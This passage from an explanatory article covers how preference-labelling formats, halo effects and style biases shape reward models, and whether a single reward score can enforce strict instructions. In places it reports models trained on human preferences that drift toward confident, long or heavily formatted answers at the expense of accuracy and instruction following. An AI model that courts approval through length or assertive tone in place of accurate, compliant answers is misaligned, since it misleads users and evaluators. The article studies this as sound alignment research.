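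With thumbs-up buttons and star ratings, people judge one answer at a time. They can easily judge tone, layout and obvious typos this way, but thoroughness is much harder to judge because they may not know what the answer left out. Hsee (1998) found that people judged a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more favourably than a set of 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones, as long as they didn't see the two sets together. Similarly, a full answer with one clumsy sentence could get a lower rating than a thinner but tidy one.

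Showing two answers side by side lets labellers notice missing content, but it doesn't show them whether either answer followed the prompt. Answers of 130 and 140 words would look equally acceptable, even though both break the 100-word limit. A side-by-side comparison could also add to the advantage of long answers if labellers treat extra words as extra content. In another of Hsee's studies, students offered more for a music dictionary with 20,000 entries and a torn cover than for a like-new one with 10,000 entries, but only when they saw both.

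A number helps most when it comes with something to judge it against. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant who had taken an unfamiliar exam. Students who did not know the range of scores gave an applicant with 1,100 points an average rating of 5.1 out of 10 and one with 1,400 points 5.8. When students knew that 1,100 was the worst score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. "140 words, limit 100" should therefore work much better than a word count alone. A pass or fail would also work, since attributes with only two values are often easy to judge even without a comparison.

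Researchers disagree about whether preferences depend more on the answer scale or on whether people see the options together or separately. Slovic and colleagues had people choose between smaller payments soon and larger payments later. People chose the sooner payment 75% of the time, and those who rated each payment on its own favoured it 76% of the time. The later payment came out ahead only when people named a cash price, which suggests the scale was responsible. But *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports that preferences between gambles depended on whether people saw them together or separately, and not on whether they chose or named a price. A team that replaces side-by-side clicks with star ratings changes both the scale and how people see the options, so the two sets of labels may not mean the same thing.

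### How liking an answer colours the other boxes on the form

Adding a box for instruction following may not separate it from appeal, because a general impression can alter people's judgment of particular features, which is known as the halo effect. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same Belgian college instructor, who spoke English with a marked accent. The instructor was warm and respectful towards students in one film, but cold and distrustful in the other, saying the weekly quizzes were needed because students couldn't be trusted to do the reading.

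Students who saw the warm version liked the instructor much more. Most of them also found the instructor's looks appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found the same looks irritating. About half of those who saw the warm version found the accent appealing, but the great majority of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. To check that the instructor hadn't smiled more in one film, the researchers showed both films without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of looks and mannerisms barely differed between the two.

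Most students denied that how much they liked the instructor had influenced their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version got the direction backwards, saying that the instructor's accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like the instructor less. A labeller who says they chose answer B because it "covers the brief better" may also be sincere but wrong about the reason for their choice.

The halo effect is likely to be weaker when a question has a correct answer, such as whether a text has more than 100 words, than when it is a matter of taste, such as whether an accent is appealing. Liking answer B is unlikely to change a labeller's word count. It is far more likely to change their answer to "How well did it follow the instructions?", which leaves room for a general impression. Reading the whole text doesn't fully prevent the effect. Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier experiment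 in which male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed that an attractive woman had written it, and the difference was especially large when the essay was poor.

The form should break instruction following into specific questions, such as "Does it contain an exclamation mark?", and put them before the overall question. This order at least makes labellers look at the constraints before they choose a favourite. The experiment with the instructor didn't test whether it removes the halo effect, and labellers may still form an impression in the first few seconds of reading.

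These results suggest different uses for the common formats:

| Format | What it is likely to favour | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of two, with no checks shown | The most noticeable difference, often appeal | Measuring taste |
| Pick one of two, with pass or fail shown | The requirement, perhaps too strongly | Instructions that really are requirements |
| "How much better is it?" | Much the same as picking one | Finer grades of the same judgment |
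| Score one answer at a time | Polish and freedom from obvious flaws | Attributes with a clear standard, shown on screen |
| "At what point would you switch?" | A more even trade-off, with many unusable replies | Finding out how firm an instruction is, on a small sample |

### What the main datasets asked

Developers of image generators have trained on answers to different questions. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compares the labeling instructions for three widely used datasets.

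Pick-a-Pic showed people two images with the instruction "Click the image you personally prefer," which openly asks for taste. According to *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), the labels came from users of a web application who wanted the images, rather than from paid crowdworkers, and the application had gathered 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) adds that the users submitted their own prompts and could declare a tie. Someone who typed "three red apples" knows whether the number matters, so that person's click on an attractive picture of four may be a valid judgment. It becomes misleading when a reward model applies it to someone who needs exactly three.

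People ranked four images to produce the labels in the HPD datasets, which were used to train a series of reward models called HPS. They were instructed to consider "personal aesthetic appeal", "text-image alignment" (faithfulness to the prompt) and "image quality". A labeller can't tell from those three phrases how to rank the most beautiful image if it has the wrong number of apples.

ImageRewardDB, which also used rankings of four, placed the least emphasis on taste. Labellers were asked to judge "image-text alignment, high fidelity, and harmlessness", and they wrote descriptions and gave numerical quality ratings before ranking the images. Mannering and colleagues suggest that these steps may have focused labellers on quality and slowed them down. The reward model trained on these labels showed a weaker preference for attractive faces than the others in their comparison. This is consistent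 with their finding that asking about fidelity rather than aesthetic preference weakens the preference for such faces without removing it. But the datasets differ in more than their wording, so the model's weaker preference can't be attributed to any one difference.

"Fidelity" is also a poor word to use in a question for labellers. Mannering and colleagues used it in their experiment to mean image quality, but a labeller could just as easily take it to mean faithfulness to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a different number of apples, a sharp, realistic photograph of four would have high fidelity only in the first sense. A clearer question is "Does the image show everything the prompt asked for, in the right number?"

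InstructGPT's 2022 labelling guidelines are an early example of telling labellers what to do when criteria conflict. The criteria were helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Labellers were to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because Ouyang and colleagues considered those more important in a finished model. For borderline cases, the guidelines suggested imagining which answer one would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

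This ranking settles some conflicts, but not the one between the two bottle descriptions. Both are truthful and harmless, so the labeller can compare them only on helpfulness. The guidelines counted both following the user's intention and writing in clear language as parts of helpfulness, so that criterion includes both the word limit and the quality of the prose.

### Two ways to ask about the water bottle

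The simplest version shows the prompt and the two descriptions, and asks:

> Which description do you prefer?

This is likely to favour answer B. The question invites labellers to judge by taste, the mountain path is easy to notice, and nothing on the screen shows that the text is 40 words too long. A few careful labellers will count the words and choose A, but their votes will look like ordinary disagreement about style. The labels will also barely separate B from an equally vivid description that keeps to both limits. With the invented rewards used earlier, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for the description that keeps to the limits, labellers would prefer the better description only about 52% of the time. These labels would suit a study of taste, but they are a poor basis for training a model to respect limits.

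The second version prints a word count beside the limit under each description, and asks:

> The shop's page cuts off anything after 100 words. Could the shop publish each description as it stands, and would the description tell a buyer what they need to know? If both descriptions pass, which would sell the bottle better? If neither passes, choose "neither".

Here answer A wins because B would lose its last 40 words. Appeal still matters when both descriptions pass, so a vivid 95-word description would beat A, and it would also beat B whenever labellers applied the rule. The question about what a buyer needs keeps "Steel water bottle." from passing just because it is short. The exclamation marks are easy to delete and don't affect whether a description passes, but labellers can still count them against a description when comparing two that pass.

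If the page has plenty of room and the owner just likes short copy, the sentence about the cut-off is false, and the labels will rate B lower than the owner would. A designer who doesn't know the reason for the limit could ask a few shop owners, before writing the guideline, how long a really good description could be before they would refuse to use it.

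## Estimating which attributes the labels reward

A team that buys or inherits labels can't change the question people were asked, but it can estimate what the labels reward by comparing people's verdicts with measured differences between the outputs. Psychologists call this policy capturing. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) places it in a tradition that goes back to Hammond's work in 1955. Hammond pictured a judge who can't observe a quality directly and must infer it from visible cues. Policy capturing estimates how much weight the judge gives each cue.

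### From choices to weights

The researcher takes pairs of outputs written for the same prompt, scores each output on a list of attributes, and fits a regression to the choices:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{B preferred})}{P(\text{A preferred})} = \sum_k w_k\,(x_{Bk} - x_{Ak}) + (m_B - m_A) + c$$

Here $x_{Bk}$ is B's score on attribute $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that attribute. The $m$ terms represent how well each model does in general, and $c$ allows for any tendency to pick the answer in one position. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the reward written as a weighted sum.

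For the two water-bottle descriptions, suppose a regression gives a weight of 1.0 to liveliness and −0.3 to each broken constraint. If B is one unit livelier than A and breaks two constraints, the log-odds in its favour are 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, which corresponds to the 60% vote for B used earlier. The ratio of the weights means that, in these invented labels, one unit of liveliness makes up for just over three broken constraints.

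To compare attributes measured in different units, such as words, points and counts, researchers usually divide each one by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. Each attribute's weight is then the effect of a fairly ordinary difference in that attribute on the preference label.

Comparing outputs for the same prompt matters because prompts can affect both an output's attributes and its rating. A request for a legal summary gets longer answers than a request for a pun, and may also get lower ratings. A regression across prompts could then suggest that people dislike length. Anything two outputs share cancels out when they are compared within the same prompt.

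The $m$ terms deal with a similar problem. A strong model may win because it reasons well and also happen to write at length, so leaving out the $m$ terms would inflate the weight on length. Including them helps to isolate what people value. But a reward model usually receives only the text, not the name of the model that wrote it, so it can learn to reward any habit that winning models share. An auditor who wants to predict what the reward model will learn should also run the regression without the $m$ terms.

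Because a weighted sum is compensatory, the regression will produce an exchange rate even if every labeller used a strict cut-off.

### What can distort the weights

Attributes that usually appear together are hard to separate. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. They estimated the effect of each formatting feature on its own, then alongside the others, and then with length and language features added. The figures show how much one standard deviation of each feature raised an answer's odds of winning:

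| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

The last column comes from a slightly smaller set of votes, but that accounts for little of the change. An auditor who tested lists alone would conclude that people like them, but with the other attributes included, the effect of lists is too small to distinguish from zero. Long answers with bold text and lists are common, and the data contain too few answers with only one of these features, so neither figure is the true effect of lists. Controlling for length also removes some of the effect of real quality, since a longer answer may be more complete.

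Which attribute ranks highest also depends on which attributes are included. Chen and colleagues included length when they analysed PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, and it had the largest weight. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same dataset but instead used an automatic classifier to score qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and found that reasoning and nuance mattered most. Well-reasoned, nuanced answers probably tend to be longer, so the two results may partly reflect a preference for the same answers.

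Measuring an attribute poorly usually makes its estimated weight too small. If helpfulness is measured badly, the regression assigns some of its effect to attributes correlated with it, such as length. An AI judge's mistakes in measuring an attribute cause the same problem.

Even a well-measured weight combines how much people care about an attribute with how often they notice it. Xing argues that comparisons alone, no matter how many, generally can't separate the two. A small weight on word limits could mean that labellers don't mind overruns or that few of them count words. Showing labellers a word count would help only in the second case.

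### Style control on leaderboards

The best-known use of this kind of regression is on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote. Arena turns the votes into a public ranking. In 2024, Li and colleagues added response length and formatting to the ranking model, an adjustment known as style control. Zilinskas and colleagues use the same approach for Compar:IA:

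$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta f)}}$$

The $\beta$ terms are the two models' strengths, $\Delta f$ is the difference between the answers on style feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is that feature's weight. The ranking uses only the $\beta$ terms, so a model gets no credit for the part of its record that its formatting can explain. On the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means winning odds of ten to one, the 19% increase in odds for bold text equals about 30 points. A model whose answers consistently had one standard deviation more bold text than its rivals' would lose roughly that much in this ranking.

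Adjusting for formatting alone moved mistral-large-2512 from 3rd to 24th of 116 models and gpt-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 models by at least ten places. But Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ones measured capability better. They recommend publishing both adjusted and unadjusted rankings, so that readers can see how much a model's rank depends on presentation.

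Adjusting the ranking for presentation is a sensible use of the method. It estimates how the models would rank if all the answers had been alike in the measured features of presentation. The adjusted ranking can't reflect how well models follow instructions if voters never rewarded them for it.

### What people rewarded in PRISM

The PRISM data allow a direct comparison between what people say they want and what they reward. Before using any chatbot, participants rated how important attributes such as "factual and informative" or "safe" were to them. Each participant then held about six conversations. Up to four models answered the first message of each one, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues' analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses from 21 models.

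They used a linear regression, since the outcome was a rating rather than a choice, and compared responses within each conversation. These are the changes in rating for one standard deviation of each feature, with the other features, the model and the position held fixed:

| Feature | How Chen and colleagues measured it | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Word count, on a logarithmic scale | +5.56 |
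| Relevance to the prompt | Similarity in meaning, scored by a language model | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | Number of formatted lines | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of defects such as cut-off endings | +1.58 |
| Caution | Number of caveats and warnings | +0.05 |
| Refusal language | Number of refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the largest effect, although the survey had no question about it. Ratings in a typical conversation spanned 52 points, so an advantage of 5.56 points is modest but real. Most of the variation within conversations remains unexplained. Which model wrote each response and where it appeared accounted for 19.5% of the variation, and adding all twelve measured features raised this to 25.6%.

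Some of the reward for length was probably deserved. The median response had only 57 words, and at that length a few more sentences can add something useful. Participants also rewarded length more when their prompts were longer and when the topic was controversial. In later turns, they compared two responses from the same model, so differences between models couldn't explain their preferences. Length still had the largest effect, at 1.84 points, followed by relevance at 1.12.

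After each conversation, participants also rated the response they had chosen on the attributes from the survey. They rated longer responses as more "factual and informative", but these ratings were almost unrelated to the number of figures and names per 100 words, which was meant to measure the same attribute. Participants may have treated length as a sign of truth, or they may have found longer answers more informative, which they often are even when they are no more accurate. The item asks about both qualities at once, so the ratings can't separate these explanations.

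The survey answers did not predict how people weighted the text measures. If participants who said they cared more about an attribute had also rewarded its text measure more, the average of the seven interaction terms would have been clearly positive. It was 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the text measures with other participants' ratings. They split the participants into two halves and used one half's ratings to build a profile of how factual, creative or safe people found each model. In the other half, participants who gave an attribute high priority did favour models rated highly on it, and the average interaction rose to 0.93 points. When the researchers matched each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average fell to −0.06, so the result doesn't only reflect a general preference for good models.

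So people's stated priorities gave some indication of which perceived qualities their ratings favoured. A labeller who says "I care about accuracy" may well favour answers that seem accurate to readers, but the statement gives little idea of how much they reward length.

Concrete requests were more informative. Participants who more often asked for shorter answers in the written comments from their other conversations gave less weight to length, and this held when Chen and colleagues counted only comments from earlier conversations. An auditor who wants to know how labellers treat length should therefore ask them about length, as in the earlier question about when they would switch from B to A.

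The reasons people give for a particular choice have the same limits. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes on data-analysis reports written by AI agents. Users could tick reasons for their choice, and they ticked "More complete" most often. In regressions that controlled for the model and the other measured features, reports with more figures and tables were more likely to win, as were those that took longer to produce. Those reports may have been more complete, but a report with more charts could also look more complete to someone who hasn't checked what is missing.

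### How much inaccuracy voters accept on Arena

PRISM has no good measure of whether an answer was true. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) tried to supply one for Arena by having an AI judge, GLM 5.2, score the accuracy of every response from 0 to 10. They fitted a choice model to 115,396 votes, with thirteen response features such as length, tables and emoji.

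They didn't assume that each point of accuracy was worth the same. The model estimates a separate loss for every score, compared with a perfect answer from the same model with the same style, and requires only that lower scores never do better. The losses are in logits, the units of log-odds, so they convert directly into win rates. The last column below divides each loss by 0.39, the average user's gain from one standard deviation of length:

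| Accuracy score | Loss compared with a 10 | How often the 10 wins | Extra length that would offset the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% | 0.3 standard deviations |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% | 7.4 |

Accuracy had the largest effect of any attribute, but mostly at the bottom of the scale. A perfect answer beats one scored 7 only 57% of the time, while an answer scored 7 beats one scored 3 73% of the time. For comparison, an answer one standard deviation longer than another wins 60% of the time if everything else is equal.

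A drop from 10 to 7 therefore takes about 0.74 standard deviations of extra length to offset (0.29 / 0.39). The middle 80% of responses ran from 81 to 1,700 tokens. If lengths are roughly log-normal, an increase of one standard deviation slightly more than triples the length, and an increase of 0.74 makes a response about 2.4 times as long. Lengthening an answer from 200 to about 480 tokens could then offset a minor error. Offsetting a drop from 10 to 3 would require making the answer around 50 times as long, which is hardly ever possible.

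These rates are averages over votes and prompts, and most prompts don't set a word limit. But the rates give an idea of how much length could affect votes on prompts that do. At these rates, the 40 extra words in the bottle description (140 instead of 100) are worth about 0.11 logits, which alone would win only 53% of votes. With the earlier penalty setting of β = 0.1, ideal training would turn that small advantage into a 75% share for the longer answer.

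The accuracy scores also contain errors. Fradkin and colleagues had a second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescore a sample, and the two judges agreed on whether an answer's accuracy was low, middling or high 81% of the time. But the second judge agreed on only 46% of the answers that the first had scored as middling. Random errors like these usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so voters may care more about accuracy than the table suggests. Voters who asked a question because they didn't know the answer may also have missed errors that the judge caught.

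### Does the curve look like a cut-off?

If voters applied a cut-off rule to accuracy, the loss would be close to zero above their minimum and very large below it. The estimated curve partly resembles this. The loss is 0.29 logits when accuracy falls from 10 to 7, another 0.47 from 7 to 4, and another 2.1 from 4 to 1. Voters seem to penalize large errors much more heavily than small ones, as they would under a soft cut-off.

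A smooth curve could also hide sharp cut-offs. If one voter rejects everything below 3 and another rejects everything below 6, their combined votes decline gradually. Errors by the AI judge smooth the curve further, because some answers scored 4 deserve a 2.

But Fradkin and colleagues' equation can't show that anyone refuses to trade accuracy for style. It adds the loss from inaccuracy to the gains from length and formatting, and has no term that lets the effect of length vary with accuracy. A given amount of length therefore offsets the same loss at every level of accuracy. A better test would check whether length still helps among answers scored 3 or below. If voters reject these answers outright, length should make no difference there.

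Arena's "both bad" button adds information that a forced choice can't provide. Users pressed it in 15% of comparisons. Fradkin and colleagues treat "both bad" as a third option with a value of its own:

$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{e^{V_0}}{e^{V_0} + e^{V_A} + e^{V_B}}$$

On an average prompt, $V_0$, the value of rejecting both answers, is set to zero. If two perfect answers each have a value of 1, the formula gives a 16% chance that the user rejects both. If both scored 3 for accuracy instead, each value would fall by 1.3 to −0.3, and the chance of rejecting both would rise to 40%. In either case, a user forced to choose one would be equally likely to pick either answer.

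The "both bad" vote gives the labels an absolute standard, which a cut-off needs. But in this model, users are less likely to reject two bad answers when the answers are longer, so length can still compensate for faults. Users can also vote "both bad" for any reason. To find out whether broken instructions lead to rejection, an auditor would need to know which instructions each answer broke.

### Averages hide different kinds of voter

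A single weight for an attribute can describe very few users. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that an answer with a table beats an otherwise identical answer without one 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the answer without the table. About 46% dislike emoji. Users agree more about length, with only 9% preferring shorter answers.

An estimated 16% of users give accuracy no weight. That figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers a less accurate answer. Without this assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the data about equally well.

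A version with three types of user fits better than either. In it, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it 5.3 times the average. If the loss of 0.29 for an answer scored 7 is scaled by these weights, the perfect answer would win about 82% of the time with the 17% group and 51% with the 48% group. The overall 57% may therefore come mostly from one user in six, while the rest are close to indifferent.

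These may not be fixed types of people, as Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge. The model treats every vote as if it came from a different person, so it can't distinguish a user who never cares about accuracy from one who cares when asking about medicine but not when asking for a joke. Inaccuracy also hurts an answer's chance of winning less on prompts where the winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted. On those prompts, an answer with a perfect accuracy score wins only 54% of the time against one that scores 7.

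PRISM links each person's ratings, and Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people reward length. But with about six conversations per person, they couldn't estimate any individual's weights reliably. Adding personal information to their predictions raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model added 1.11. An auditor probably needs far less data to learn that labellers differ than to learn what each one rewards.

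Specialists may weight attributes differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions. Length had no detectable effect once the regression included how much content was unique to each answer. The researchers preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources, but increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points.

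A team also cannot assume that an AI judge weighs attributes as people do. Four AI judges in the same study favoured a wider range of sources more strongly than the researchers did, and two of them strongly favoured longer answers. Sun and colleagues found that people chose reports with more figures 13% more often than AI judges did, while the judges stressed validation and consistent numbers in their explanations.

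### A confident tone hides factual errors

The Arena and PRISM results don't show whether voters knowingly accept inaccuracy. An earlier experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that they often don't notice it. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 900 outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked, while another group marked errors in the same outputs. A regression estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

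In a second experiment, hidden instructions made models answer either cautiously or assertively, and the researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, they compared the share of answers in which each group found a factual error:

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

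The assertive answers contained the most errors, and the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. People also gave more assertive answers higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), but this may be because good answers sound more confident, not because tone raised the scores. The missed errors do show that part of the low weight on accuracy comes from people failing to notice errors, as Xing's model would predict.

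Tone had no significant effect on how often crowdworkers reported a broken formatting or length requirement. This is encouraging for anyone collecting labels on instruction following, because a confident tone may not make an overlong answer harder to notice, as it does a false statement. But the crowdworkers weren't reliable on these requirements either. They marked such errors in 3.2% of the normal answers, while the researchers found none in the ones they checked.

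Crowdworkers who marked errors before giving an overall score produced scores that followed those errors more closely. This supports the earlier advice to ask the specific questions first. It also matters to auditors, because people labeling alongside a checklist may give errors more weight than they would without one.

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They see this as evidence that such training raises assertiveness more than quality, but call it preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

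### The missing measure: did the answer obey the prompt?

Neither accuracy nor relevance shows whether an answer followed explicit instructions. The 140-word bottle description is accurate and, by Chen and colleagues' measure, highly relevant. That measure compares the meaning of the answer with that of the prompt, so cutting 40 words from the description would barely change its score.

Fradkin and colleagues' accuracy score includes a little instruction following. For creative or subjective prompts with nothing to verify, they told the judge to score consistency and whether the response followed the instructions. But the same score also covers factual accuracy, so their estimates don't isolate the value of obeying a word limit. The Compar:IA regressions include no measure of compliance.

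The closest result comes from Hosking and colleagues, whose ten error types included broken format and length requirements. Six types lowered the overall score, and the other four were the rarest. Broken requirements appeared in 1% to 5% of each system's outputs, which would put them among the six. But this is weak evidence about how much people care, because there were so few cases and crowdworkers sometimes reported breaches that weren't there. In a much smaller set of 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that experts penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. This shows that people can notice a formal mistake, although the prompt hadn't required the citations to match.

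An auditor can add the missing measure of instruction following without collecting new labels. Many prompts contain constraints that a short program can check, such as a maximum length, a required format or a banned word. The program marks whether each answer met each constraint, and the auditor adds the difference between the two answers to the regression, alongside length and the other attributes. Each important kind of constraint needs its own term, because a constraint on a pick-up time shouldn't count the same as one on an abbreviation.

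Word limits need extra care because more words may make an answer more attractive but also push it over the limit. The auditor should include prompts without a limit to measure how length affects preference when it breaks no instruction, and then see how much that effect changes when a limit applies. If long answers win just as often on both kinds of prompt, the labels don't reward staying within the limit.

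New labels on edited answers would give a cleaner estimate. An editor could cut answer B to 95 words while keeping the mountain path and the lively style, and labellers could then choose between the two versions. With one vote from each labeller, about 200 votes would usually be enough to tell a 60–40 preference from an even split. Only half the labellers should see the word count. If only that half favours the shorter version, the others probably care about the limit too but don't notice that the longer version breaks it.

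## Checking what a single reward score can represent

A reward model can combine length, tone and broken limits in more complicated ways than the weighted sums used to analyse labels, but it still gives each output a single number. A team that has told its labellers to treat a word limit as a requirement needs to know whether a single number can represent that requirement in training, or whether it reduces every requirement to a trade-off.

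### One number can hold a strict rule

Take one instruction that an output either passes or fails, and an appeal rating from 0 to 10. This score puts the instruction first:

$$r = 11 \times \text{pass} + \text{appeal}$$

Here "pass" is 1 if the output follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The least appealing output that passes scores 11 and the most appealing one that fails scores 10, so every pass outranks every failure. Between two passes or two failures, the more appealing output scores higher. A single score can therefore exactly represent a rule that ranks outputs first by instruction following and then by appeal.

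The same formula solves the school secretary's problem. The secretary passes a note to parents if it meets at least two of the three constraints. Note A then scores 11 + 4 = 15, note B scores 11 + 7 = 18, and note C scores 10, so B wins. A weighted sum of constraints met and appeal couldn't put B alone at the top, because it adds as much for the third constraint as for the second. The new score is also a single number, so that weakness comes from the weighted sum rather than from using a single score.

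A single score can represent any consistent ranking of a finite set of outputs, where "consistent" means that if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z. Giving each output one point for every output it outranks is enough. A chatbot with a maximum answer length can write only finitely many answers, so in principle a single score can rank them by any consistent rule, however strict. The weights grow quickly, though. Two pass-or-fail instructions in strict order need weights of 22 and 11, and each further instruction doubles the largest weight, which reaches 5,632 with ten instructions.

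A reward model learns its score from votes, though, and under the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of 11 means the worse output wins about one vote in 60,000. Labellers are never that consistent. If one in 20 overlooks a broken limit and picks the livelier text, the compliant text wins 95% of the votes, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.9. The compliant text still scores higher as long as most labellers notice the broken limit, but by a much smaller margin.

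Fitted rewards reflect only differences, so they also can't show where the cut-off lies (11 in the score above). Labellers have to supply that information through a "neither is acceptable" option.

### Why two continuous attributes don't fit

The score of 11 works because an output either passes or fails. If both attributes vary continuously, no single score can represent a strict priority rule. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard argument in 1954.

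Suppose an image's faithfulness to the prompt, x, and its appeal, y, can each be any number from 0 to 1, and faithfulness always comes first. Suppose also that some score r(x, y) represents this rule.

1. Fix a level of faithfulness x. The image with appeal 1 beats the image with appeal 0, so r(x, 1) is higher than r(x, 0). Between any two different numbers there is a fraction, so choose one that lies between these two scores.
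2. Now take any higher level of faithfulness. Even its dullest image beats the most attractive image at level x, so its two scores both lie above r(x, 1), and so does the fraction chosen between them.
3. Every level of faithfulness therefore has a fraction of its own. But it is possible to put all the fractions in a list, one after another, and Cantor proved that no list can contain every number between 0 and 1. There aren't enough fractions to go round, so the score can't exist.

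Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) note in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* that, similarly, a strict order over three continuous attributes doesn't fit into two scores, one over four doesn't fit into three, and so on.

Debreu's argument matters less in practice because measurements have limited precision. If a tool reports faithfulness to two decimal places, a weight of 1,100 makes each step of 0.01 worth 11 points, more than appeal can contribute on a ten-point scale. A single score can then give faithfulness strict priority, but this is probably a bad rule, since a difference of 0.01 may be measurement error and would still outweigh any difference in appeal. Goswami and colleagues show that strict priority breaks continuity only in such marginal cases, so the argument mostly excludes a rule that few teams would want. A team that sets a minimum for faithfulness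 is using a pass-or-fail measure again.

A more ordinary obstacle is that the network may not detect the difference that matters. Dong, Yu and Poupart point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) that a reward model scores an output only through the features its network extracts, so two outputs with the same features must get the same score. If the features don't distinguish 100 words from 101, the reward model can't enforce a 100-word limit, however clear the labels are.

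### Averages bring the trade-off back

Reinforcement learning raises a model's average reward, and the strict rule no longer holds once rewards are averaged, even if the score ranks every output correctly. Suppose training could produce any of three models. The lively ones sometimes break the instruction because they write close to the word limit and can't count words exactly.

| Tuned model | Follows the instruction | Appeal | Average of 11 × pass + appeal | Average of 100 × pass + appeal |
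|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100% | 5 | 16 | 105 |
| Lively | 90% | 9 | 18.9 | 99 |
| Lively, with fewer slips | 99% | 9 | 19.9 | 108 |

With a weight of 11, training favours the lively model over the careful one, even though the lively model breaks the instruction one time in ten. This would hold until the lively model's compliance fell to about 64%. With a weight of 100, training favours the careful model over the lively one, but the model with fewer slips still beats the careful one. For any weight W, four extra points of appeal can offset a failure rate of up to 4/W, so raising the weight lowers that limit but never brings it to zero.

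Users would often want this trade-off between appeal and following instructions. A shop owner who publishes a hundred descriptions may gladly shorten one that runs too long if the other 99 are much livelier. The average is wrong only when no gain in appeal could justify any added risk of failure.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded expected utility theory in the 1940s, proved that a person's choices between risky options maximise the average of a single score if and only if they satisfy four conditions. The first three are that the person can compare any two options, that the choices are consistent in the sense above, and that mixing both options with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. The fourth, continuity, is that if one outcome is best, another is in the middle and a third is worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as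 good as the middle one. With the weight of 11, a 64% chance of a lively description that passes, and otherwise a lively one that fails, is as good as a plain description that passes. A strict requirement breaks continuity, because for someone who finds any chance of failure unacceptable, no such gamble is exactly as good as the plain description.

In 1954, Hausner showed that choices satisfying the other three conditions, but not necessarily continuity, still maximise the averages of an ordered list of scores. The person compares the options' averages on the first score and moves to the next score only if they are equal.

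Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many scores the list needs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a simple case where two are enough. They assume that one kind of outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe one. A safe outcome then gets the pair (0, u), where u is its ordinary score, and an unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). In the table, the careful model averages (0, 5) and the lively one (−0.1, 8.1). The careful model wins because 0 is higher than −0.1, and the second numbers don't matter.

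Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to agents that take many steps, assuming that past events don't change what the agent should prefer from then on. They prove that, as with ordinary rewards, there is a fixed way of acting that is best from every starting point and requires no random choices. The more familiar alternative, maximising one reward while capping the failure rate, guarantees neither property. They also compare the approaches using an agent that must get past a danger zone. The agent cuts through the edge of the zone when it is penalised for time spent there or when the cap is above zero. It takes the longer, safe route when it is given the ordered pair of scores or a cap of exactly zero.

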